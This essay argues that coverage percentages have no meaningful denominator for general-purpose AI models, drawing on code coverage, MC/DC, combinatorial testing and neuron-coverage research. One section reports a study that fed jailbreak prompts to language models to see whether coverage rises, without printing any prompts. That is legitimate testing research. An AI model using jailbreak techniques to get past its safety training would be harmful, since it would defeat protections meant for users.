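# Why test coverage has no meaningful denominator for general-purpose AI models

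## What a coverage percentage needs

Test coverage measures how much of something a set of tests, called a test suite, has exercised. Engineers usually report it as a percentage. For example, a vending machine with four buttons that accepts three kinds of coin has twelve combinations of button and coin, so a tester who tries nine of them has covered 75%. The denominator is the full set of twelve combinations. For a large language model, the kind of AI system behind a chat assistant, it is much less clear what the denominator could be.

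The standard definitions don't specify which items to count. ISTQB, a body that certifies software testers, defines coverage in its *Standard glossary of terms used in Software Testing* as the degree, expressed as a percentage, to which a test suite has determined or exercised "specified coverage items", so somebody has to specify the items first. Zhu, Hall and May give a more formal version in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (1997): a measure of test adequacy is a function that takes a program, its specification and a set of tests, and returns a number from 0 to 1. They add that the number does not depend on whether the outputs were correct. Coverage of the vending machine would still be 75% if all nine tested combinations delivered the wrong drink.

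### Counting items

A count denominator is a finite list of items, such as the twelve combinations or the branches of a program. Coverage is the number of items the tests exercised divided by the number on the list. Anyone can calculate this for any list, but the result is informative about the machine only if three conditions hold, at least roughly.

The tester must be able to write the list without looking at the tests. For the vending machine, the tester can read all twelve combinations off the front panel. A tester who compiled the list from the test log would find only the nine tested combinations and report 100% coverage. A tester who had tried only two would also report 100%.

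One test of an item must also stand for the whole item. "Tea with a one-euro coin" looks like a single thing, but it is a group of events: the purchase can happen with a full or an empty water tank, or just after a refund. Testers call such a group an equivalence class when they treat its members as alike, and the assumption that the other members pass if one of them passes is the uniformity assumption. Bernot, Gaudel and Marre (1991), in *Software Testing based on Formal Specifications*, wrote it out as a formula. If a property holds for one value v₀ in the group, it holds for every value v in the group:

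P(v₀) ⇒ for all v, P(v)

They admit that this is a strong hypothesis, but defend it by noting that testers often assume it anyway, usually without writing it down. In their framework, a successful test run establishes correctness only together with hypotheses about the program, and the stronger the hypotheses, the fewer tests the tester needs. At the extreme, a tester who assumes the program is correct needs no tests.

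An example from Bernot and colleagues shows how easily an assumption of uniformity can fail. A function has to decide whether a list of numbers is in ascending order. The first pair and the remainder can each be in order or not, which gives four relevant cases. Two reasonable-looking tests, the lists (5, 3) and (4, 2, 6), both cover only the case where the first pair is descending and the remainder is in order. Bernot and colleagues therefore split the inputs into the four cases and assume uniformity only within each. They can do this because a formal specification of the function supplies the cases.

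Items in the same group can also behave differently because of their histories. The same paper describes a faulty program for a stack, a pile of values from which a program can read or remove only the top one. Two stacks each hold the single value 1, but a second value was earlier added to one of them and then removed. When a 0 is added to both, reading the top value correctly returns 0 for one stack but returns 2 for the other. A tester who grouped stacks by their contents would have treated the two as the same item.

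The last condition is that the items counted are relevant to failure. A tester could count the 40 screws in the vending machine's case, tap 30 of them, and report 75% again. The list of screws is complete and independent of the tests, but it has almost nothing to do with whether customers get their tea. For program code, Groce, Alipour and Gopinath (2014) write in *Coverage and Its Discontents* that, across realistic programs, test suites and faults, suites with higher coverage should tend to find more faults, and not merely because they are larger. Even a moderate correlation would justify preferring the suite with the higher figure, but they considered it unsettled whether even that holds for code.

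### Weighing situations by probability

A count gives every item the same weight, however often people use it. Suppose the sales records show that the three untested combinations make up 1% of purchases. The nine tested ones then account for the other 99%. If one of the untested three is the best-seller, the tested nine might account for only 60%. The machine, the tests and the count of nine out of twelve are the same in both cases.

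This second kind of figure uses a probability denominator, which is a fixed distribution over situations. The tester computes the figure by adding up the probabilities of the situations that the tests exercised. When situations are so varied that hardly any occurs twice, this sum stops being useful, and testers instead draw a sample from the distribution to estimate how often the system will fail in use. Zhu and colleagues call random testing "representative" when the tester draws the inputs from a distribution that represents the software's operation.

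The distribution has to stay the same between the tests and the period the figure describes. If the owner moves the vending machine from an office to a swimming pool, the old sales shares no longer describe its customers. The tests also have to come from that distribution, or the tester has to be able to reweight them to match it. Say a tester buys 100 cups of tea and 100 cups of soup, and the only failures are ten cold soups. The raw failure rate is 5%. If real purchases are 98% tea and 2% soup, the rate for customers is 10% of 2%, or 0.2%. The correction multiplies each result by the ratio of how often the situation occurs in use to how often it occurred in the tests. The tester needs both numbers and cannot correct for a drink they never bought.

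### Models, contexts and agents

A general-purpose model is one that its developer releases without a fixed task. People use the same large language model to draft letters, explain a medical report or write software. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and produces a response one token at a time. Everything it reads before it responds is its context: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, any files, and the results of any tools. The choice of each token usually involves chance, so the same context can lead to different responses.

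An agent is a model that acts over many steps by calling tools, such as a search engine or a command line, and reading their results. Its trajectory is the full sequence of its actions and their results. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) reports that agents often take more than 40 steps to resolve an issue in a software project, and that the record of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens. An early mistake can cause a failure that appears only at the end. Each tool result also becomes part of the context for the next step, so after the first action, some of the agent's input comes from websites, files and other programs that the tester may not control.

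The most literal counterpart to the twelve combinations would be the set of all possible contexts. This set is finite, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, but it is far too large to test. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different contexts of exactly 1,000 tokens, and a billion distinct tests would cover one in every 10⁴⁹⁹¹ of them. Nearly all of these contexts are gibberish that nobody would type. One test would also not be enough for a single context, because responses vary by chance. Huo and colleagues likewise note that one run may not characterise an agent's behaviour in a given scenario. Any usable denominator therefore has to group contexts, weight them by probability, or count something else.

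### The argument and its disputed premises

The case against coverage percentages for general-purpose models has the following form.

1. A coverage percentage needs either a count denominator or a probability denominator, and it informs about behaviour only if the conditions for that denominator hold.
2. No known list for a general-purpose model meets all three conditions for a count denominator.
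3. Nobody knows a fixed distribution of the model's future use.
4. So a reader cannot learn from a coverage percentage for such a model how much of its possible behaviour the tests checked.

A percentage needs a denominator. A tester who weights items by the harm a failure would do, instead of using a plain count or a probability, still needs a list of items and must also defend the weights. Engineers also use coverage for other purposes, such as finding untested items, and the argument does not apply to those uses.

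The claim about lists is disputed, because researchers published a series of lists for agents in 2026. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) counts the agents that a system can reach, the tools that each agent may or may not use, and the routes by which one agent hands work to another. *Skill Coverage* (2026) counts constraints on agent skills (packaged instructions for a kind of task), and treats a constraint as covered whether the agent obeyed it or broke it. These lists do well on a condition that many others fail, which is that a tester can write the list down before running anything. They come from the system's declared structure or its written instructions.

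Uniformity is harder to achieve. *AgentAssay* (2026) defines tool coverage as the share of an agent's available tools that the tests invoked, so tests that invoke three of ten tools score 0.30. The paper notes that one call with a trivial input counts as much as calls with many different inputs, and it adds a separate measure for input diversity. A single harmless search would count as coverage of the search tool, although the agent might behave differently when a search result contains hostile instructions.

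Coverage of program code can be counted exactly. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined the points where an agent's harness, the ordinary software that surrounds the model, branches depending on the model's output. Of 165 such points that handle tool actions, existing tests had exercised every outcome at 63 (38%) and at least one outcome at 101 (61%). These percentages measure how thoroughly the tests exercised the harness, but the model can respond in a great many ways that all take the same branch. The paper also found larger gaps where a test has to reconstruct a changing context or explore an open-ended range of values.

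Even whether a test exercised an item can be a matter of judgement. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) uses the requirements written in a prompt as its list of items. It counts a requirement as covered when directing a language model's attention to it makes the test easier for that model to predict, by more than a set threshold. The numerator therefore depends on the choice of model and threshold as well as on the tests.

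On this evidence, the premise about lists holds given current knowledge, mainly because of uniformity, but the evidence does not prove that no list could ever work. Huo and colleagues, writing in August 2026, found no widely accepted standard of adequacy for testing agents and describe practitioners as relying on judgements specific to each project. Some of the proposals also do not contradict the premise. An agent with ten tools and a page of written requirements is much narrower than the model inside it, so a list may work for the agent without working for the model.

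*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, is also a serious challenge to the claim about future use. They take conversations that users had with an earlier OpenAI model, remove the last response, and have a new model write it instead, so the users in effect supply the distribution. According to the paper, this "largely decomposes coverage into a sample-size problem" and the problem of auditing the responses for misbehaviour. For rare failures, they suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the bias, which is the soup calculation on a larger scale.

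Yet Williams and colleagues also write that usage distributions shift with new tools, world events and seasonal habits, among other things. Their forecasts are conditional on the traffic they sampled. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a plainer account of the same work, adds that in these experiments the method could not be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Strictly speaking, they accept that there is no fixed distribution of usage, but they dispute whether this matters. Last month's traffic may be close enough to next month's to forecast the more common kinds of misbehaviour, and a developer may care more about likely behaviour than possible behaviour. Whether the shifts matter is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between ordinary chat and an agent with a newly added tool.

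### Missing denominators and chosen ones

People compute coverage percentages of tools, branches, written requirements and past conversations, so denominators exist, but each is somebody's choice, and the percentage changes with the choice. "There is no denominator" is defensible if it means this, and false if it means that no denominator exists. Suppose an agent's tests use three of its ten tools. If its developer merges the seven unused tools into one tool with seven options, tool coverage rises from 30% to 75%, although the agent can do exactly what it could before and nobody has run another test.

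Testers of ordinary software also have to choose what to count, so that choice alone is not the problem. They can count statements or branches, which give different percentages, but once they choose, the source code determines which statements or branches are on the list. A tester who chooses to count topics of conversation still has to decide what the topics are, how finely to divide them and where to stop. Possible denominators for AI models vary widely in how much they leave to the tester. A developer's configuration determines the list of tools, and users determine the contents of past traffic, but a list of scenarios may be entirely the tester's invention.

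A chosen list can still be a sensible denominator. If a hospital permits its staff to use a model for 40 named tasks and has tested 30 of them, the 75% figure helps it plan testing for the other ten. But the figure doesn't indicate what the model will do when a nurse asks for something that isn't on the list.

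## Code coverage in ordinary software

Programmers have measured code coverage since the 1960s. Ordinary software is the best case for a count denominator because the source code supplies the list of items, but even here 100% coverage is weaker evidence than it sounds.

### One function, several percentages

Suppose the vending machine owes a customer a refund if it dropped no cup or poured cold water. At the end of the day, a short function goes through the log of purchases and counts the refunds:

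```
1  refunds = 0
2  for each purchase in the log:
3      if no_cup or cold_water:
4          refunds = refunds + 1
5  return refunds
```

Line 3 is a decision with two conditions, each true or false for a given purchase. Statement coverage is the share of the five lines that the tests ran. Branch coverage is the share of outcomes that the tests produced at the points where the program can go either way. There are four outcomes here, because the loop on line 2 can take another purchase or stop, and line 3 can lead to a refund or not. Condition coverage counts the true and false values of the individual conditions, of which there are also four. Path coverage counts complete routes from the first line to the last.

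Three tests each give the function a log with a single purchase. In test A the machine dropped no cup but the water was hot, in test B nothing went wrong, and in test C there was a cup but the water was cold. If the program evaluates both conditions every time, coverage builds up like this:

| Tests run | Statements (of 5) | Branches (of 4) | Condition values (of 4) | Paths for logs of up to two purchases (of 7) |
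|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 75% | 50% | 14% |
| A and B | 100% | 100% | 75% | 29% |
| A, B and C | 100% | 100% | 100% | 29% |

Test A alone reaches 100% statement coverage, although it never checks that a satisfied customer gets no refund. Test C completes condition coverage but adds nothing to path coverage, because a different condition leads it down the same path as test A.

The last column needs a limit on the length of the log because of the loop. Each purchase either leads to a refund or doesn't, so there are 2ᵏ possible paths for a log of exactly k purchases and 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 for all logs of up to k purchases. That makes 7 paths for up to two purchases, 2,047 for up to ten and more than two million for up to twenty. The function doesn't limit the log's length, so the number of paths is unlimited and path coverage has no denominator until the tester picks a limit. With a limit of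 ten purchases, the same three tests cover 0.1% of the paths.

Suppose the programmer mistyped line 4 as `refunds = 1`. All three tests still pass, with full statement, branch and condition coverage, yet the function is wrong for every log with two or more refunds. A single test with two cupless purchases exposes the fault, although it reaches only 75% branch coverage and 50% condition coverage. The uniformity assumption fails here because line 4 gives the right count the first time it runs and the wrong count after that.

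### Modified condition/decision coverage

Two tests would give line 3 full branch and condition coverage: one purchase with no cup and cold water, and one with neither problem. Both tests would still pass if the programmer had typed "and" instead of "or". Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) catches this mistake by requiring tests that show each condition can change the decision by itself. In the simplest form of MC/DC, each condition needs two tests that differ only in that condition and lead to different decisions. Tests A and B do this for the missing cup, and tests B and C do it for the cold water. Both pairs share test B, so three tests are enough for two conditions.

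*A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), written for aviation engineers, explains that the number of tests needed for MC/DC grows slowly with the number of conditions in a decision. For conditions joined by "or", the tester makes all of them false once, then makes each one true while the others stay false. That takes n + 1 tests for n conditions, which is also the general minimum. Testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. The difference matters because real decisions can be long. The tutorial cites a count of logical expressions in software from five airborne systems, in which two expressions had at least 36 conditions. At 100 tests per second, testing all 2³⁶ combinations of 36 conditions would take almost 22 years, while MC/DC might need only 37 tests.

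Developers of civil aircraft software follow the DO-178C standard, the successor to DO-178B. It sorts software into levels by how badly a failure could affect the aircraft, and level A is for software whose failure could prevent continued safe flight and landing. Under DO-178B, as Hayhurst and colleagues describe it, levels A to C need statement coverage, levels A and B also need decision coverage (a close relative of branch coverage), and only level A needs MC/DC. Two companies that sell testing tools describe the requirements of DO-178C. Rapita Systems' *What is MC/DC?* says the standard still requires MC/DC at the highest level, and LDRA's *DO-178C & Structural Coverage Analysis* (2025) gives the target for each kind of coverage as 100%.

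To reach these targets, engineers are supposed to derive tests from the software's requirements, rather than read the code and write a test for each line. They then measure how much of the code those tests ran. If some code never ran, they have to find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

The denominator for MC/DC depends on how the programmer writes the code. In an example from the tutorial, the programmer can compute a value E from three conditions on one line, as "E := (B or C) and D", or on two, as "A := B or C" followed by "E := A and D". The two versions behave identically, but the one-line version needs at least four tests to achieve MC/DC, while three can be enough for the two-line version. Translating the program into machine instructions also changes what the tests have to cover. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate by the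 testing specialist Boris Beizer that a suite covering every source statement may cover 75% or less of the resulting machine-level statements.

MC/DC also still relies on the uniformity assumption within each condition. Suppose a requirement limits a value x to at most 5,000. Tests with x at −30,000 and 30,000 make the condition "x ≤ 5000" true once and false once, which satisfies MC/DC. They would also pass if the programmer had typed 500 instead of 5000. Hayhurst and colleagues therefore recommend testing just below, at and just above the limit, which is more than MC/DC requires.

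### Combinations of settings

Combinatorial coverage counts combinations of input values or configuration settings instead of parts of the code. Ten on/off options have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 complete combinations. There are 45 ways to choose two of the options and four ways to set each pair, which gives 180 pairs of settings. Each test sets all ten options, so it covers 45 of these pairs. Two tests, one with everything off and one with everything on, cover 50% of the pairs but 0.2% of the complete combinations.

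The same arithmetic gives 960 combinations of three settings. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), shows a set of 13 tests that covers all of them.

Small combinations are a good denominator only if failures rarely need large ones. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, looked for evidence of this. They examined 329 error reports from the development of a large NASA system for scientific data, and worked out how many conditions had to coincide to trigger each failure. For example, if a microwave oven fails only when its power is on "high" and its timer is at 20 minutes, the number is two. They then compared the NASA system with earlier data on recalled medical devices, the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server. The 2010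 guide lists the cumulative percentages:

| System | One condition | At most two | At most three | Most that any failure needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 4 |
| Browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 6 |
| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 6 |
| NASA system | 68% | 93% | 98% | 4 |

The guide offers a possible explanation. In a sample of avionics code, 74% of the expressions that controlled a branch or loop used one variable, and 94% used at most two. If programs rarely check many variables at once, failures that depend on many variables should also be rare.

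Kuhn and colleagues concluded from the 2004 data that if no fault needs more than n conditions to trigger it, and each input has only a few possible values, then testing all combinations of n values is effectively as good as testing everything. They suggest an n between four and six, but admit that nobody can know the right number for a system in advance. A device with 20 inputs and ten values for each has 10²⁰ possible input combinations, but they estimate that about 20,000 tests could cover every combination of four values.

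The data are biased because they include only failures that somebody noticed and could explain. A fault that occurs only with eight particular settings would rarely cause a failure, so it would rarely appear in a bug report. The medical figures also come from only 109 of 342 recalls, because the other records lacked enough detail. According to the 2010 guide, testing pairs alone may miss 10% to 40% of bugs or more. On its web page *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, NIST reports that in several studies, testing combinations of four to six values found every fault that exhaustive testing found, but it adds that there is no guarantee of finding all defects.

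The method also has limits that don't depend on n. Most real inputs can take a great many values, so the tester has to group them into equivalence classes and assume that the software treats every value in a class the same way. Kuhn and colleagues add that the method may work less well for software whose behaviour depends on the order of events.

### Theories of adequacy

*Toward a Theory of Test Data Selection* (Goodenough and Gerhart, 1975) defines two properties that a rule for choosing tests would need for a pass to prove that a program is correct. A rule is reliable if the test sets that satisfy it either all pass or all fail. It is valid if, whenever the program is faulty, at least one test set that satisfies the rule reveals a fault. If a rule has both properties, one successful test set is a proof, because a faulty program would make some satisfying set fail, and reliability means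 that every other satisfying set would then fail too.

The mistyped refund function shows that the rule "run every statement" is not reliable, because Test A passes and the log with two cupless purchases fails, although both run all five lines. Whether a rule is reliable and valid also depends on the faults in the particular program, and a tester who already knew those faults would not need the rule.

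In *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy*, Weyuker (1986) instead listed properties that any sensible standard of adequacy should have, without requiring an adequate test set to prove anything. One is that an adequate set stays adequate when the tester adds more tests. Another is that two programs can behave identically and still need different tests, as the two ways of computing E do. Her axioms also allow for tests that are adequate for each part of a program but inadequate for the whole, so a manager cannot just add up the coverage of the parts.

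Weyuker also required that every program have some adequate test set, which is not always true if adequacy means full statement coverage. Suppose the programmer adds two lines to the refund function that sound an alarm if the number of refunds drops below zero. The count starts at zero and only goes up, so no log can set off the alarm. The function now has seven lines, and no test suite can run more than six of them, or 86%.

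No tool can identify, for every program, the lines that some input can reach, so unreachable lines cannot always be left out of the count. If a line comes directly after a calculation, for example, the program reaches it only if the calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary calculation finishes, and a tool that could always identify the reachable lines would provide such a procedure. Zhu and colleagues point out that a coverage criterion may be impossible to satisfy if it includes unreachable items, but that if it excludes them, no algorithm can always decide whether a test suite satisfies it.

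For statements, this is usually a small problem. A programmer who reads the alarm code will quickly see that it can never run, and can then delete it or record it as an exception. The denominator may be uncertain by a few lines, whereas the list of paths is endless.

### Coverage and the detection of faults

How code coverage relates to failure is an empirical question, but it is hard to study because the set of faults in a program is usually unknowable (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014, *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*). Researchers therefore often plant small artificial faults in a program and count how many a test suite detects, a technique called mutation testing.

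Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, tested how strongly coverage correlates with a suite's ability to find faults in five open-source Java programs, the largest with 724,000 lines of code. A larger suite tends to cover more code and also to find more faults. To separate the effect of coverage from that of suite size, they drew 1,000 random suites of each size (3, 10, 30, 100 tests and so on) from each program's existing tests, for a total of 31,000. They measured each suite's statement coverage, decision coverage and coverage under a criterion similar to MC/DC.

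They compared the suites using Kendall's τ, a measure of how well two rankings agree. τ is 1 if suites with higher coverage always detect more faults, and about 0 if coverage and fault detection are unrelated. When they ignored suite size, τ was between 0.79 and 0.95. When they compared only suites of the same size, τ fell in every program, typically to a low or moderate level. For the document library Apache POI, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the size of the suites and the kind of coverage. For the date library Joda Time, it fell from at least 0.80 to essentially zero. The kind of coverage made little difference.

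How weak the remaining relationship looks depends on how the suites are scored. The share of all planted faults that a suite detected generally had a moderate correlation with coverage at a fixed size. The correlation was generally low when the score counted only faults in code that the suite had run. But this second score leaves out the main benefit of higher coverage, which is that the tests reach more code. It measures whether suites with higher coverage also test each piece of code more thoroughly, and there is no strong reason to expect that they do. The moderate correlation is therefore better evidence on whether coverage helps to find faults.

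Other researchers objected to how people read the study. *Should We Use Mutation Score Instead of Coverage for Measuring Test Suite Effectiveness?* (2015), a post by a mutation analysis researcher, responds to online discussions that took the study to mean that coverage adds little to a simple count of tests. The post says the study's main result is the strong relationship between coverage and the detection of planted faults before controlling for test suite size.

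*Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), by Gopinath and colleagues, starts from the observation that developers seldom compare several suites for the same program and instead want to know whether the one they have is good enough. The paper therefore compares suites across many open-source projects, and reports that statement coverage predicted the detection of planted faults better than block, branch or path coverage did. Adding suite size to the statistical model did not improve the prediction. Inozemtseva and Holmes reply that this may be misleading, because coverage and size rise together, so adding one to a model that already includes the other can improve the prediction only slightly.

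Researchers also disagree about whether to hold suite size fixed at all. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), a group that includes Holmes, argue that size is neither a confounding variable nor something an experimenter should set directly. A developer who sees a gap in coverage writes another test to fill it, so the suite grows because of the coverage target. Holding size fixed removes part of the target's effect in practice. It also leaves less variation in coverage to study, since random suites of the same size, drawn from the same pool of tests, often have similar coverage.

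Inozemtseva and Holmes also suggest that the aviation requirement for MC/DC may raise costs without necessarily raising quality. Their data support this only weakly, because no test suite in the study came near 100% on the criterion that resembles MC/DC. The full suites of the five programs reached only 9% to 70%, and the random suites were subsets of these. Some of the earlier studies they review found the relationship only at very high coverage. They reply that this would be of little use to most developers, who rarely reach that level, but developers of level A software have to reach it.

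### What 100% leaves out

Full statement coverage means every line ran at least once during the tests. If somebody also checked the results, this rules out faults that produce a wrong result every time a line runs. A low figure is often more useful than a high one, because the tests provide no direct evidence about a line they never ran. Inozemtseva and Holmes accept this use of coverage and object only to treating a percentage as a quality target.

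Code coverage cannot reveal missing code. Suppose the owner of the vending machine also promised a refund whenever the machine keeps a customer's change, but the programmer forgot to implement the refund. The missing check has no lines, branches or conditions to count, so the three tests still reach 100% on all three measures. Hayhurst and colleagues likewise point out that tests derived from the code cannot find a requirement that the code fails to implement.

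Aviation engineers therefore keep a second list, the written requirements, and check that every item on it has tests. If somebody had written down the promise about change, it would have a test, and that test would fail. The two lists partly check each other, since code that no requirement calls for shows up as a gap in the first list's coverage, and a requirement that no code fulfils shows up as a failed test from the second. If nobody wrote the promise down, both lists can be 100% covered while customers lose their change. Much of what users will expect from a general-purpose model is also unwritten.

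## Coverage of neurons and internal features

A tester learns almost nothing about a language model from code coverage, because nearly every prompt runs the same code. A fairly short program turns the prompt into numbers and multiplies them, layer after layer, by the model's weights, which are numbers learned in training. A request for a poem runs the same lines of code as a request for medical advice, and the weights determine how the model responds to each.

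*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) tested neural networks that recognise images, steer cars or detect malware, and found that one random input achieved 100% code coverage for most of them. The paper proposed counting the neurons that the tests activate instead.

### Neuron coverage

A neural network consists of neurons, small units that each combine several numbers into one output and pass it on. Pei and colleagues treat a neuron as activated if its output is above a chosen threshold t. Neuron coverage (NC) is the share of neurons that the tests activated. For a set of tests T and a set of neurons N:

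NC(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x ∈ T}| / |N|

The formula printed in *DeepXplore* counts a neuron as covered only if every test activates it. This appears to be a slip, because the surrounding text implies that one test is enough, and *RobOT* (2021) defines the measure that way.

Suppose a tiny network has four neurons, which respond to wheels, headlights, noses and the colour red. Its car score is the sum of the wheel, headlight and red outputs, and its face score is twice the nose output. It chooses the label with the higher score.

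| Picture | Wheel | Headlight | Nose | Red | Car score | Face score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red car | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 0 | Car |
| Face | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Face |
| Clown | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Car |

At a threshold of 0.25, the red car activates three of the four neurons and the face activates the remaining one, so two passing tests reach 100% coverage. The same two tests reach 75% at a threshold of 0.5 and 50% at 0.7. The network mistakes the clown for a car, but the clown doesn't raise coverage at any threshold, because each neuron gives the same output for the clown as for one of the other pictures.

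Pei and colleagues use the example of a clown's red nose to explain why random tests miss errors. Few pictures strongly activate both the "nose" and "red" neurons, so random tests are unlikely to include one. But their coverage measure counts each neuron separately, so it cannot show whether any test activated both at once.

### Finer criteria

Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues proposed several more detailed measures in *DeepGauge* (2018). Most of them depend on the range of outputs each neuron produced on the training data. That range is 0 to 1 for all four neurons in the table below, which follows the definitions in *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026).

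| Criterion | What it counts | Red car and face | With the clown |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-multisection neuron coverage (k = 4) | Sections reached, after dividing each neuron's training range into k equal sections | 8 of 16 (50%) | 50% |
| Neuron boundary coverage | Outputs below or above the training range | 0% | 0% |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | Outputs above the training range | 0% | 0% |
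| Top-k neuron coverage (k = 1) | Neurons that were among the k most active in their layer | 2 of 4 (50%) | 50% |
| Top-k neuron patterns (k = 2) | Different sets of most active neurons | 2 patterns | 2 patterns |

None of these criteria registers the clown. Dividing each range into 100 sections instead of four wouldn't change that, though it would lower the 50% to 2%. The two boundary criteria have a different purpose. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) describes boundary coverage as a rough approximation of how a network behaves in corner cases. It is hard to see what 100% boundary coverage would mean, since every neuron would have to leave its training range, and for some neurons there may be no sensible input that causes this.

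A criterion that counted pairs of neurons would register the clown, the only picture that activates both "nose" and "red" at a threshold of 0.25. The toy network has six pairs of neurons, but a single layer of 4,096 neurons has about 8.4 million. Ren and colleagues left such combinatorial coverage out of their experiments because the computation it requires grows too fast.

*DeepXplore* also generated tests by altering inputs so that they activated new neurons and made several similar networks disagree. These tests achieved 34.4% higher neuron coverage on average than the same number of random inputs, and they exposed thousands of errors. But Pei and colleagues wrote that high neuron coverage alone may not produce many errors.

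Later researchers doubted that coverage contributed much to finding errors. Li, Ma and colleagues argued in *Structural coverage criteria for neural networks could be misleading* (2019) that high-coverage suites probably found errors because their creators had searched for errors, not because of the coverage. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues examined this in *Is neuron coverage a meaningful measure for testing deep neural networks?* (2020) by modifying existing test generators to increase neuron coverage. The suites with higher coverage detected fewer defects, contained inputs that were less natural and were more biased towards particular output classes. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) says that high coverage does not indicate that a testing method is effective. Nearly all of this work used networks that process images.

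### Jailbreak prompts and paraphrases

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, applied five coverage criteria to four language models, the largest with 27 billion weights. They started with 1,500 ordinary queries and added either 500 paraphrases of them or 500 jailbreak prompts, which try to make a model produce content its developers trained it to refuse. They wanted a criterion under which coverage rises little for the paraphrases, which are redundant tests, and a lot for the jailbreak prompts.

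The table shows how much each measure rose in the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text. Each figure is the increase relative to the measure's starting value, averaged over the four models.

| Criterion | 500 paraphrases added | 500 jailbreak prompts added |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 3.2% | 15.2% |
| Top-k neuron coverage | 7.5% | 17.4% |
| Top-k neuron patterns | 33.0% | 33.0% |
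| TensorFuzz coverage (clusters of similar layer outputs) | 24.1% | 45.9% |
| Neural coverage (how much a layer's outputs vary, separately and together) | 2.8% | 44.0% |

Zhou and colleagues concluded that neuron coverage and top-k neuron coverage are relatively effective because they distinguish the two kinds of addition and behave similarly across models. Neural coverage was competitive but varied more from model to model. Top-k patterns were useless for this purpose because almost every query counted as new, including the paraphrases. In the attention layers, 1,500 ordinary queries produced between 1,474 and 1,500 different patterns.

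When Zhou and colleagues replaced 500 of the ordinary queries with jailbreak prompts, neuron coverage in the attention layers rose by about 11% on average, even though the total stayed at 1,500 queries. Coverage fell by about 0.5% in the other main type of layer, which processes each position in the text separately. In the three larger models, the difference between jailbreak prompts and paraphrases shrank as the model wrote more of its response.

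It is less clear that the criteria detected failure. Two of the four models had no safety training, so a jailbreak prompt had no trained refusal to overcome, yet one of them showed the largest rise in neuron coverage (24%). Zhou and colleagues suggest that the unusual templates and instructions in jailbreak prompts may partly explain the rise. The study did not include equally unusual but harmless prompts, which would have helped to separate the effect of unusual wording from that of failure.

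The results also provide little information about coverage as a percentage. Three of the five criteria are open-ended scores with no denominator. Neuron coverage has a denominator, but Zhou and colleagues had to set a different threshold for each model, from 0.1 for the smallest to 50 for the largest. With these thresholds, the ordinary queries covered 30% to 53% of the neurons in the attention layers, but these figures don't show which model the queries tested more thoroughly. Zhou and colleagues note that they were interested in changes in coverage, not precise values.

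They also left out the criteria that need each neuron's range of values over the training data, since running all of that data through a large model would take too long. Just storing the internal states for 8,000 queries took 5.2 terabytes.

### Errors compared with harmless changes

Ren and colleagues included the control that the jailbreak study lacked. They fine-tuned several language models, including BERT, T5 and Llama-2, for tasks such as classifying news or judging whether two questions mean the same thing. They then took 5,000 test inputs that the model classified correctly and made two copies of each, both with small changes to characters or words. One copy left the model's answer unchanged, and the other made it wrong.

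If coverage were sensitive to errors, the copies that caused errors would raise it much more than the harmless ones. Across seven criteria, the difference averaged only about 0.3 percentage points. In decoder-only models, the type behind most chat assistants, strong neuron activation coverage rose by 21.8 points with the harmless copies and 22.6 with the ones that caused errors. Nearly all of the increase came from adding new text, whether or not it caused errors.

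One difference was larger than the average. In decoder-only models, neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.75 rose by 1.9 points with harmless copies and 4.1 points with errors. Many of the small differences were also statistically significant, so coverage seems to contain some information about errors, though not much.

The criteria were more useful for measuring how varied the tests were. Ren and colleagues built suites from many slight variations on a small number of texts and compared them with the original, more diverse suite. Coverage put the suites in the expected order in 26 of 33 combinations of model and criterion setting. For Llama-2 with a threshold of 0.75, neuron coverage was 37.1% for the diverse suite and 28.4% for an equally large suite of variations. Suites that included a second category of text also usually scored higher, with the expected ranking in 30 of 33 cases. Ren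 and colleagues conclude that the criteria can help assess simple kinds of diversity but are "largely a placebo" for revealing errors.

### Neurons and the three conditions

A tester can list a network's neurons without looking at the tests, which is the first requirement for a denominator based on a count, but must still choose what to include. Ren and colleagues counted the outputs of several steps inside each layer but excluded the intermediate values used to calculate attention. They also averaged each neuron's output over all the tokens in a text, so a strong response to a single word could disappear in the average. Zhou and colleagues used only the last token of the query.

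The threshold for counting a neuron as active affects coverage more than the list of neurons does. The same 5,000 inputs covered 96.6% of Llama-2's neurons with a threshold of 0.25, 60.3% with 0.5 and 37.1% with 0.75. There is no natural point at which a neuron becomes active, unlike a branch in a program, which is either taken or not.

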